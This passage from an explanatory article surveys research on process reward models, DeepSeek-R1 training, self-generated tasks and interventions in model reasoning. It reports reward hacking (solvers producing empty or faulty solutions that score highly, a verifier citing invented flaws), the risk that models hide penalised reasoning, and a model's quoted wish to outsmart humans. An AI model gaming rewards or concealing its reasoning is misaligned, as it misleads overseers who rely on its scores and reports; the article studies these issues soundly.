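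The problems were also easy enough for ordinary trained labellers to check. For *Hard2Verify*, by contrast, experts spent over 500 hours grading 1,860 steps in solutions to olympiad-level problems, or about 16 minutes per step. At that rate, grading 800,000 steps would take one person more than a century of full-time work.

MATH has since become easy for AI models. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested a small solver from Alibaba's Qwen team. It scored 87.1% on MATH by majority vote over eight attempts, without a reward model. OpenAI had needed GPT-4, 1,860 attempts and 800,000 human grades to reach 78.2% on its subset. By late 2025, leading models were also scoring near the maximum on competitions that grade only final answers, so a reviewer now has far fewer errors to find on such problems.

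### Models replace the graders

Human grades are expensive, so developers looked for automatic ones. The most common method has a model finish a partial solution several times, for instance eight. If any of the eight attempts reaches the right answer, the last step of the partial solution counts as correct. Another method has a language model judge each step directly.

Zhang and colleagues trained otherwise similar process reward models on each kind of label, taking the human labels from OpenAI's published data. They tested how well each model found the first error in a solution and chose the best of eight.

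| Source of the step labels | Training solutions | Finding the first error | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Repeated attempts | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| No reward model, majority vote | none | not applicable | 66.2% |

The error-finding score combines two rates: the share of flawed solutions in which the reward model finds the first error and the share of sound solutions that it accepts. The model trained on human labels scored clearly higher than the others, with the least training data. On olympiad problems, it found the first error in 35.7% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged 12.7% of sound ones, while the model trained on repeated attempts found the first error in 12.7% and wrongly flagged 58.7%.

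The order reverses in the last column, and none of the three reward models beat a simple vote. The fraction example helps explain the reversal. Once the sixes have been crossed out to give 1/4, every attempt to finish the solution reaches the right answer, so the automatic method labels the bad step correct. A test that scores only final answers rewards this mistake, while a stricter grader may reject the solution and lose a point. This also casts some doubt on OpenAI's headline result, which came from the same kind of test. The 78.2% score measures how well the reward model found right answers, and may understate or overstate how well it judged reasoning.

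Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping only the solutions where both placed the first error at the same step. The large reward model trained on these solutions scored 78.3 at finding errors and 69.3% at choosing the best of eight solutions, beating both voting and the model trained on OpenAI's human labels. It was built on a larger model than the one trained on human labels, but a version of the same size still reached 73.5 and 67.6%. So by January 2025, carefully filtered automatic labels were producing better reward models than the human dataset.

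They scored much lower on harder material. The same large reward model's score fell from 78.3 to 37.3 on *Hard2Verify*. Weaker graders tended to mark nearly every step as correct. General-purpose models did much better, led by GPT-5, which averaged 86.5% across correct and incorrect steps. That test dates from October 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

*Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes an automatic labeling method that needs neither people nor repeated attempts and gives better results than labeling by repeated attempts. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found step labels particularly important for locating errors, but the best-scoring model it compared with its own was the Qwen reward model, which was trained on machine-generated labels. The evidence that step-level feedback helps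 has therefore held up better than the evidence that people must provide it.

### Training a solver on step grades

Reinforcement learning is much more likely to exploit a reward model's flaws than choosing among solutions is, because training keeps changing the solver toward whatever scores well. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a small solver on hard competition problems with a process reward model's scores as its only reward. The scores climbed above 0.9 out of 1, but the solver got fewer than 4% of the problems right. Training with one reward model produced elaborate, faulty reasoning. Training with another produced solutions with almost no content, which scored well because they made no claims that could be marked wrong.

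This was a severe test because the solver was weak, the problems were very hard for it, and no check of the final answer constrained it. One of the two reward models was also the small Qwen grader with its machine-made labels, so the failure does not show that human grades would do as badly. Still, an empty solution is an extreme case of the neutral steps that frustrated OpenAI's first labellers, and OpenAI's scoring rule treats neutral steps as correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports reward hacking both with a reward model trained on step labels and with one trained without them, though it began later with the second.

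Mixing the two kinds of reward is safer if developers get the timing right. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes AI agents that learned to edit video from rewards for both good steps and good results. When the weight on steps stayed fixed, the agents' step scores kept rising, but their results got worse after the 30th round of updates. They kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. When the team phased out the step rewards between rounds 20 and 30, the average result was 0.568, only slightly better than the 0.559 with no step rewards.

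Dropping step grades also has a drawback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests that training on final answers teaches models to guess an answer and check it, because a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct derivation. The paper calls this a conjecture and does not test it with a training experiment. It recommends penalising a bad process as well as a wrong result.

The best evidence that a solver can learn from grades on its reasoning comes from DeepSeek, which had declined to use learned reward models when it trained R1 to reason. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to write proofs, which often have no final answer to check. Mathematicians scored whole proofs 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor gaps and 0 for fatal errors. A verifier model learned to predict these scores and list the problems it found, and its scores became the reward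 for the proof-writing model. This method lies between outcome and process supervision, since each proof gets a single grade but the grade depends on the reasoning.

The first verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right low score while citing problems that did not exist. Experts therefore graded the verifier's criticisms as well, and a second model learned to check whether each reported problem was real. The second model's average quality rating for the criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

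The system gradually replaced human graders. It collected many independent criticisms of each new proof and had the second model vote on whether they were valid. If enough valid criticisms supported a low score, the proof got that score, and if the system found no real problem, the proof got a 1. In the last two rounds of training, these labels replaced human ones entirely, and Shao and colleagues report that they agreed well with expert judgement. The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. The model had started with human grades and surpassed the best human contestants, as AlphaGo Master had in Go.

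### InT: a model corrects its own step

A step grade tells the solver where it went wrong without telling it what to write instead. Yang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *InT*, had the solver supply the missing line itself. InT is short for "intervention training", although the model makes the correction here and the human contribution is indirect. The procedure has four stages:

1. The model attempts a problem and fails.
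2. It compares the attempt with a reference solution, usually written by a person, and identifies its first wrong step.
3. It writes one replacement step. The system discards the replacement if it gives away the final answer.
4. The model trains on its own earlier steps plus the replacement, and then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning on final answers.

Yang and colleagues first checked whether the replacements helped. On 334 problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts, they let it continue from different points, 32 times each. Continuing from the original wrong step succeeded 0.07% of the time and solved 29 problems at least once. Continuing from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time and solved 80. Both rates are low, but a model can't learn from a problem through reinforcement learning if every attempt fails, so even an occasional success is useful.

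| Training | 40 olympiad-level problems | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.7% | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 21.2% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 25.6% | 34.9% |

The averages in the table exclude the model's score on its own training problems, which Yang and colleagues included in theirs. Including that score raises InT's lead over plain reinforcement learning from 3.0 points to 5.5. On the olympiad-level problems the lead is 2.2 points, or less than one problem out of 40. Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, and InT added a modest amount.

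The third row matters more for the dispute about human guidance, because training the model to imitate the reference solutions left it worse than no training at all, even after reinforcement learning. Yang and colleagues think the solutions read so differently from the model's own writing that copying them disrupted skills it already had. The same solutions helped when the model used them only to find and fix a mistake in its own reasoning. The harm from copying fits the ceiling argument against imitation, and the benefit from correction suggests that a model can usefully check its reasoning against a human's.

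The experiment does not show that InT beats step grading, because Yang and colleagues did not train a process reward model for comparison. They considered training one too expensive and doubted that existing ones worked on hard problems. InT also depends heavily on the reference solutions. When the model had to find its mistake without one, the success rate after a replacement fell from 1.56% to 0.17%. An unsolved problem has no reference solution, so the correction has to come from a better verifier or, if the proof is in a formal language, a program that checks it.

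## DeepSeek-R1: removing human reasoning examples, then bringing some back

InT relied on reference solutions, usually written by people. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason without them. DeepSeek trained it on questions with checkable answers, without showing it worked solutions or grading its steps. Its score on a difficult high-school mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Because R1-Zero's writing was hard to read, DeepSeek then trained a second model, R1, starting with thousands of examples of human-style reasoning. R1-Zero is strong evidence that a language model can learn to reason well without demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that demonstrations hold a model back, partly because DeepSeek never compared the two approaches under equal conditions.

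### Why DeepSeek left out the examples

Developers usually train a model to imitate worked solutions before using reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's researchers skipped the first stage for R1-Zero because they suspected that "human-defined reasoning patterns may limit model exploration". *DeepSeek-R1* argues that imitation caps a model's performance at the level of its human examples and prevents it from finding better ways of reasoning that people don't use.

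The supplement to the Nature version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, gives a more practical reason. Solutions that people write out often omit the checking and second thoughts that went into them. A textbook shows the route that worked, so a model that copies textbooks gets few examples of someone noticing a mistake and recovering from it. This objection is narrower than the ceiling argument, and examples that included the mistakes would answer it.

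### One group of 16 answers

R1-Zero started as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model trained only to continue text. The prompt required reasoning followed by an answer, each between its own markers, and gave no advice on how to reason. A program gave each attempt two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct answer and one for using the markers properly. The mask example left out the second reward. In the invented group below, each reward is worth 1 point, so the mean total is 1 and the standard deviation is √(8/16), or about 0.71. An attempt's advantage is again its total minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation.

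| Attempts | Answer | Format | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Right | Right | 2 | +1.41 |
| 8 | Wrong | Right | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | −1.41 |

The middle eight attempts have no direct effect on training, because their advantage is zero. Once the model always uses the markers, the format reward adds the same amount to every attempt and cancels out, so only correctness affects the advantage. To keep a single group from changing the model too much, the formula limits how much an attempt can gain from one update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference copy, which the team replaced every 400 steps.

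If all 16 answers are wrong and all use the right format, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the Nature paper, made this point in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*. The method needs a model that already answers correctly some of the time. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^16. This chance is 93% when p is 15.6%, R1-Zero's starting average on the contest, but 15% when p is 1% and under 2% when p is 0.1%.

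### Longer answers and second thoughts

The contest was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), where each answer is a number. R1-Zero reached 77.9% after 10,400 training steps, while human competitors averaged 37.8%. Taking the most common of several answers raised its score to 86.7%.

Its reasoning also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though training did not reward length. The model began to check its work and try other approaches. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", and went back to its first line. DeepSeek's researchers counted ten words associated with reconsidering, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found that these words became five to seven times as common during training.

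That count overstates the change somewhat, because longer answers contain more of most words. "Wait" became frequent only after step 8,000, and at step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum length of an answer. Accuracy also jumped at that point. The higher limit may therefore explain part of what the team calls the model's "self-evolution".

Kambhampati doubts that such phrases reveal how the model solves a problem. The reward credits every token of a successful attempt, including the dead ends, so it cannot single out the useful steps. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) supports his caution. It tested whether the reasoning pointed clearly to one answer by having a second model guess the answer from the text. It concluded that rewards for final answers do not ensure that the reasoning points clearly to one answer, or that it affects the answer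 at all. R1-Zero's self-checking may well have helped it, but the model's accuracy doesn't show that an auditor could rely on the text.

### What people put back

R1-Zero sometimes switched between English and Chinese within one chain of thought, and people found its reasoning hard to follow. Its closing summary gave only the final answer. It was also weak at writing and at following instructions. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model in four stages:

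1. The model imitated thousands of examples of reasoning in a natural, first-person style.
2. It went through reinforcement learning on reasoning questions, with an added reward for the share of words in the target language.
3. DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate about 800,000 examples. Around 600,000 were correct reasoning samples, mostly from the stage-two model, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation.
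4. A second round of reinforcement learning added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The first-stage examples began as solutions from R1-Zero. It produced several for each problem, and the team kept those with correct answers and readable formatting. Annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. Most of the reasoning therefore came from R1-Zero, and people mainly supplied the style. The team chose this style largely for commercial reasons, since users find first-person reasoning more engaging. The team admits that the style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that R1-Zero's raw reasoning might have the potential to go beyond human habits of thought.

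| Test | R1-Zero | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| Chinese high-school olympiad 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

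Imitating a few thousand human-style examples in stage one raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%, a large gain for so little data. The stage-one model's mathematics scores were still low compared with R1-Zero's, which DeepSeek's researchers attribute to the small number of examples. But R1-Zero had completed its reinforcement learning and the stage-one model had not yet had any, so the base model is a fairer comparison for judging whether the examples did damage.

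The last column is better evidence for DeepSeek's hypothesis. R1 ended up 9.3 points behind R1-Zero on the Chinese olympiad and 4.3 points behind on GPQA, as one would expect if the examples had narrowed its reasoning, but it was slightly ahead on AIME and 15.9 points ahead in programming. R1 also had to learn many more kinds of task, and its first round of reinforcement learning limited answers to half the length allowed late in R1-Zero's training. Either difference could explain the losses.

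### What one language cost

The language reward is the only change that DeepSeek tested by itself. The team took a small model with 7 billion parameters, which had already learned by copying R1's outputs, and trained it with and without the reward. The reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, while the model trained without it gradually began to mix languages. Mathematics scores were about the same in both runs, and programming scores were slightly lower with the reward.

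The supplement shows the loss only on a graph. Both programming curves stay between roughly 38% and 50%, so the gap is under about 12 points, and the team calls it "slight", which suggests that it is far smaller. This directly measures the performance lost by making the reasoning more readable, and the loss was small. The result may not carry over to R1, which is nearly a hundred times larger than the model tested. The small model also mostly kept to one language without the reward, with around 86% consistency or better, so the reward had little to correct. Keeping to a single language is also only part of readability, and nobody measured what R1 lost by adopting a conversational style.

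### Which parts of an answer DeepSeek scored

For tasks where no fixed rule could be used to judge the answer, such as writing, DeepSeek trained reward models. The helpfulness model scored only R1's final summary, because the team wanted to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning. The harmlessness model scored the whole response, including the reasoning, to catch dangerous content there. Scoring the reasoning for harm could make auditing harder, because a model penalised for what it writes in its reasoning may learn to leave it out.

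The team avoided learned reward models during large-scale reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and logic. It had found them vulnerable to reward hacking, and retraining them takes more computing power and complicates the process. For example, when the team trained a model against the helpfulness reward model for several hundred steps, the reward scores kept rising while the trained model's performance on programming contests fell. DeepSeek therefore used rewards of this kind only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage.

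DeepSeek's researchers also had trouble with process reward models, which OpenAI had used to choose among finished solutions. They found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether a step was correct. Machine labels could be unreliable, and human labelling was too slow to scale up. The researchers agreed that such models help rank finished answers, but judged the benefit too small to justify the extra resources in their own training.

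DeepSeek also tried a tree search inspired by AlphaGo. Text allows far more continuations than a board position does, so they had to limit how many the search explored, and it tended to get stuck on mediocre ones. They also struggled to train a network to evaluate half-finished answers the way AlphaGo Zero evaluates board positions. R1-Zero's training relied on a clear final score, as AlphaGo Zero's did, but didn't use the search that had improved AlphaGo Zero's moves.

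### How much R1-Zero owed to people

R1-Zero's final training used no human demonstrations, but its earlier training included a vast number of them. Whereas AlphaGo Zero started with random settings, R1-Zero started from a model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, mainly in Chinese and English, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek's researchers acknowledge that this text contained many examples of written reasoning, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Some web pages in the training data also contained answers generated by OpenAI's models.

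DeepSeek tested part of this concern with Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematics model released a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After reinforcement learning alone, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for a conventionally trained version. On the 2025 contest, which came out after the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. So a model can learn this way without having read the output of an earlier reasoning model. The model's training text still included human mathematics, which may have been essential. DeepSeek's early attempts with two other small models failed, as both began to repeat themselves when their answers got longer.

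In another DeepSeek experiment, imitation worked better than independent practice. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning. A version trained only to imitate the 800,000 examples prepared for R1 scored 72.6%. That is still below R1's 79.8%, so the result is compatible with the idea that a model can't surpass the source it imitates. But a smaller model can be so far below its source that imitation is the better option.

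### New abilities or better choices

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning adds abilities or makes a model use existing ones more reliably. The case against added abilities relies on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained with reinforcement learning outperform their base models when k is small, but that the base models catch up when k is large.

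A hypothetical example with two problems shows how this can happen. A base model solves the first problem in 30% of attempts and the second in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 95% of attempts and never solves the second. Training raises its average success rate on a single attempt from 16% to 47.5% but reduces the range of problems it can solve. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the first.

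Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that greater reliability can amount to a new ability. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem 0.3^5, or about 0.24%, of the time. Raising each step to 70% gives 0.7^5, or about 17%. They tested this with puzzles based on four invented systems of algebra, so that the models could not have memorised the answers. After training on only single-step problems, the models could solve problems of two to five steps that they had previously failed. Their success rate on these longer problems closely followed the product of their success rates on the individual steps. Some individual skills got worse, because training maximises the average score, which can reduce performance on rarer cases.

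The disagreement is partly about definitions. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all of 128 attempts. A model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would fail all 128 about 73% of the time, but would probably succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts. By Yue's standard, the model had the ability from the start, although the ability is new for someone who needs an answer in a few attempts.

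Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. On 120 AIME problems, they ran a small base model alongside a copy trained with reinforcement learning. The base model wrote the text, but wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the program inserted the trained model's token.

| What wrote the answer | Solved on one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
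|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, with "Alright" as its first word | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choices where they differed | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

The program borrowed only about 4% of the tokens, yet the base model recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Forcing it to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word, recovered 35% of the gain. Simple rules for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later choices. Using the base model's own preferred tokens at the same points didn't either, and brought it to only 14.7%.

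The results give some support to both sides. The base model could write nearly all of a successful solution itself, as the sceptics would expect. But reinforcement learning had introduced a few decisions that the base model would not have made, and those decisions changed everything that followed. The combination also solved more problems than the trained model over 256 attempts, 67.5% against 61.4%, so training had removed some of the base model's variety. These experiments used small models, and the total gain was about 9 points, compared with R1-Zero's 62, so the balance could differ in a larger model.

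Either answer leaves the ceiling argument incomplete. R1-Zero clearly exceeded the average human contestant, but nobody has shown that it used the "non-human-like" reasoning DeepSeek hoped for. It may instead have become unusually consistent at applying methods that people had already written down.

### When practice alone stalls

Some puzzles are so hard for a model that it never finds a correct answer to learn from. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave small models 0.1 points for the right format and 0.9 for the right answer. On Sudoku, models trained with reinforcement learning alone stayed at 0.1, which means they learned the format but never solved the puzzle. Examples sampled from the model itself couldn't help either, because it produced no correct solutions.

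The team then used a solver program to write example solutions that included a wrong step, identified it as wrong and backtracked. They trained two Qwen models to imitate solutions with five such corrections, then applied reinforcement learning. The models solved 28.9% and 32.1% of the puzzles, compared with 14.4% and 11.8% when the examples went straight to the answer. This fits DeepSeek's complaint that ordinary written solutions leave out the checking, but here the team addressed the problem by adding corrections to the examples.

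The best amount of backtracking depended on the puzzle. One correction per example worked best for Countdown, where the player combines numbers to reach a target, while zero worked best for an easier pattern puzzle. The method was also fragile. The smaller Qwen model scored zero on Sudoku when its examples contained either one correction or ten.

In a separate test, imitating incorrect reasoning helped later training about as much as imitating correct reasoning on most tasks. But when Cai and colleagues shuffled the examples so that each solution belonged to a different question, training nearly stopped working. The examples seemed to help more by showing how to approach a problem than by being correct.

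Amani, Lotfi and colleagues (2025), in *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales*, used worked solutions as hints. If a problem has 16 steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole problem about once in 65,536 attempts. Given the first 15 steps, it succeeds half the time. Their method starts by revealing part of each solution, then reveals less when the model does well and more when it does poorly. Eventually the model has to solve the whole problem alone.

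They tested it on pairs of grade-school problems joined together, and on problems rewritten in base 7, where the number after 6 is written as 10. The table gives the share of problems that each of two Llama models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, answered correctly.

| Training | Pairs, 1B | Pairs, 3B | Base 7, 1B | Base 7, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
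| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 6.9% | 42.7% | 14.4% | 45.4% |
| Partly revealed solutions | 8.5% | 49.2% | 18.4% | 43.9% |
| Imitation, then partly revealed solutions | 11.3% | 42.2% | 24.5% | 49.9% |

Every method that used worked solutions beat reinforcement learning alone by a wide margin. It is less clear whether the model should imitate the solutions first. For the larger model, imitating them before the hints lowered the score by 7 points on the paired problems and raised it by 6 on the base-7 ones. Amani and colleagues suggest, as DeepSeek hypothesized, that imitation can narrow a model's search too early, but their results support this only in some cases. The hints also increased the number of ordinary grade-school problems that a model could solve over many attempts, so they seem to have done more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

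The hints did not help when a model could already solve nearly all of its training problems, which helps explain the difference from R1-Zero. A large base model that often answers correctly can learn from those answers, while a weaker model, or any model facing a much harder task, may need to be shown part of the solution.

### Removing the human problems too

R1-Zero still practised on questions people had collected, with answers they had supplied. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) removed both. One model sets itself programming tasks and then solves them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output, and the model has to work out the missing one from the other two. When the program is missing, the model gets several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description. A computer runs the code to check the answer.

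The system also rewards the model for setting useful tasks. The reward is zero for a task that the model always or never solves. Otherwise it is 1 minus the success rate, so the reward is 0.75 for a task solved in two of eight attempts and 0.125 for one solved in seven of eight. This works roughly like self-play in AlphaGo Zero, because the problems get harder as the solver improves.

The best-known version started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in programming. Training raised its average across programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best earlier model of its size trained with human-collected problems. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although this training used only code.

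Absolute Zero compares less favourably when the starting model is the same. Starting from the general-purpose Qwen model, it scored 46.8, while a rival trained on 57,000 human-collected mathematics problems scored 48.6. The highest mathematics scores also came from models trained on human-collected mathematics. So a model can make substantial progress by writing its own problems, but the results don't show that human problems were holding it back. Like R1-Zero, the Absolute Zero models had already learned from large amounts of human text, and people had chosen the task types and the checking program.

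Larger models gained more from the method, which Zhao and colleagues take as a reason to expect further progress. They also report an "uh-oh moment", in which a Llama model trained this way wrote in its reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". One odd passage is weak evidence about what the model would do, and they ask for more research on its implications. They could find the passage because the model was still reasoning in readable English.

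## Text inserted into a model's reasoning: two experiments compared

InT helped a model by replacing the first wrong step in a failed attempt. Two other experiments tested the effect of inserting outside text, good or bad, into a model's reasoning while the model is still working. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata found that nine open models, which anyone can download and run, usually recovered after a foreign paragraph was inserted, even a false one. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) found that 15 open models were much easier to distract and rarely used correct help on problems they could not solve alone. Much of the difference in how easily the models were distracted seems to come from where the text was inserted and how much of it there was.

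### How to interrupt a chain of thought

A model writes its reasoning one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. The program running the model can stop it, change the text and let it carry on. The altered text then sits among the model's own words, with no label to say that someone else wrote it. Von Recum and colleagues used this procedure:

1. A model solves a problem correctly, and the program saves its reasoning.
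2. The program cuts the reasoning at the paragraph break nearest to 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of its length.
3. It changes the text just before the cut and discards everything after it.
4. The model resumes from the altered text eight separate times. The results differ because the model picks its words partly at random.
5. The program checks the eight final answers. The main measure counts a model as having recovered if at least five are right.

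When a person helps a model and the answer comes out wrong, the problem may have been too hard, the advice may have been bad, or the model may have misused good advice. This procedure separates those causes because the model has already solved the problem once and the experimenters decide whether the inserted text is right, wrong or irrelevant. Any drop in accuracy therefore mostly reflects how the model handles inserted text rather than a helper's skill.

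### Seven kinds of insertion

The nine models had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Von Recum and colleagues used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that every model had solved, and collected about 2.9 million continuations. The table shows how often four of the models reached the right answer in mathematics when the change came a tenth of the way through the reasoning. The number at the end of each name is the model's size in billions of parameters, and "R1-Distill" models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

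| Change to the reasoning | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B | EXAONE-Deep-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct step by another model | 85.1% | 99.0% | 99.4% | 99.6% |
| Faithful paraphrase of all the text so far | 79.1% | 81.3% | 99.1% | 99.5% |
| Random characters | 80.2% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 99.6% |
| Wikipedia paragraph | 73.0% | 98.0% | 84.7% | 93.2% |
| Wrong step | 81.6% | 98.8% | 99.4% | 99.3% |
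| False mathematical fact | 82.9% | 99.0% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Opening of reasoning on an unrelated topic | 82.5% | 91.8% | 96.6% | 48.7% |

The first row is a useful control, because a model that solved a problem once may fail it on another try. The smallest model scored only 85% even after a correct step, so the false fact, which left it at 82.9%, lowered its score by about 2 points rather than 17. Most insertions barely affected the larger models. The exceptions were each specific to one model, such as EXAONE, which failed half the time after one sentence on an unrelated topic. Later insertions usually did less harm. Results in science and logic were similar, and the best models also remained accurate after repeated errors. On logic problems, QwQ-32B went from 99.8% after one wrong step to 99.1% after five, while the smallest model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

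One of the problems shows what a recovery looks like. Putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number N makes a three-digit number that is 12 less than nine times N. What is N? The new number is 500 + N, so

500 + N = 9N − 12

which gives 8N = 512 and N = 64. (As a check, 9 × 64 is 576, and 564 is 12 less.) The program cut the 14-billion-parameter model's reasoning 30% of the way through and inserted a supposed fact: nine times any two-digit number is always 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model responded, "Wait, no, that's not quite right", and went back to the wording of the problem to write its equation.

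This false fact was easy to catch by rereading the question, because it makes the three-digit number 10 more than 9N instead of 12 less. Some of the other insertions may have been even easier to recover from. The paper's example of a "wrong" step for this problem correctly states that the new number is 500 plus the original and 12 less than nine times the original. Another language model was instructed to write the wrong steps. If it often wrote correct ones instead, the near-perfect recovery from wrong steps is less impressive than it looks.

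Recovery also takes extra computation. Inserting a Wikipedia paragraph made the rest of the reasoning at least 53% longer for every model, and more than seven times as long for the smallest. Inserting a wrong step made it 9% to 32% longer for eight of the nine models. The ninth, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, wrote about five times as much even after a correct step, so its longer reasoning probably has a cause other than recovery.

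### Why a faithful paraphrase did harm

Paraphrasing the reasoning did the most consistent damage. A language model reworded everything up to the cut, with instructions to keep all the information and the order of the steps. At the earliest cut, the R1-Distill models and a small Nvidia model then scored between 78% and 86%. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 18 points lower than it did after a correct foreign step. In a separate check, GPT-5.1 judged 93% of the mathematics paraphrases equivalent to the originals, so lost content could explain perhaps 7 of those 18 points.

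Von Recum and colleagues think the paraphrases removed doubt. In the problem about N, the original reasoning wonders whether "maybe there's a simpler way" and adds "Let me see." The paraphrase announces that, for simplicity, it will use N directly. A language model classified sentences by whether they questioned the preceding reasoning, and found such doubt in 15.3% of sentences in untouched reasoning. The figure was 6.8% in the paraphrased text and 7.6% in what the models wrote next, so they carried on in the more confident style. Other insertions had the opposite effect. Doubt rose sharply just after them and returned to normal within about five sentences. (The classifier also flagged 12% of the sentences in a test set that people had judged free of doubt, so the drop by half is more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.)

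Paraphrasing also tended to shorten the reasoning. The paper reports a cut of about 60% for most models, but its table shows a cut of that size for only three of the nine. Four others shortened their reasoning by 22% to 44%, and two wrote several times as much. QwQ-32B doesn't fit the explanation well, because its reasoning became 44% shorter with almost no loss of accuracy. After an early paraphrase it scored 99.1%, while R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is the same size, scored only 83.2%. QwQ was trained with reinforcement learning, while the R1-Distill model was only trained to imitate another model's reasoning. That may have made it more dependent on a familiar style, though nobody tested this directly.

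Two training studies support the link between doubt and accuracy. In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026), researchers trained models on 800 samples of their own reasoning that reached correct answers but had expressions of uncertainty suppressed. R1-Distill-32B's score on the AIME 2024 contest fell from 80.0% to 43.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version's fell from 50.0% to 30.0%. The contest has only 30 problems. The comparison is also with the models before any extra training, so the training itself may account for part of the drop. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) reports that training a model on its own outputs can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that this may produce wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

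Some evidence points the other way. Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Prompt Intervention*, deleted the checking steps from Qwen3-8B's reasoning before it gave its answer, and accuracy went up. But the deleted checks could still have helped, since later steps could build on whatever they had corrected. A second test is stronger evidence. Replacing words such as "wait" while the model was still reasoning left accuracy stable or only slightly lower. Doubt may matter mainly when there is something to correct, and much of a model's routine checking may be redundant.

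Von Recum and colleagues also tried adding doubt by hand. On the logic problems, they put the word "Wait" directly after each insertion. When the insertion was an unrelated opening a tenth of the way through the reasoning, recovery rose by an average of 20.5 points. It rose by 3.0 points after a paraphrase at the same place, and by 0.9 after a wrong step. Adding "Wait" therefore helped much more when the model had gone off topic than when it had adopted a confident tone, which suggests that one word cannot replace a habit of questioning the reasoning.

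### Distraction and guidance

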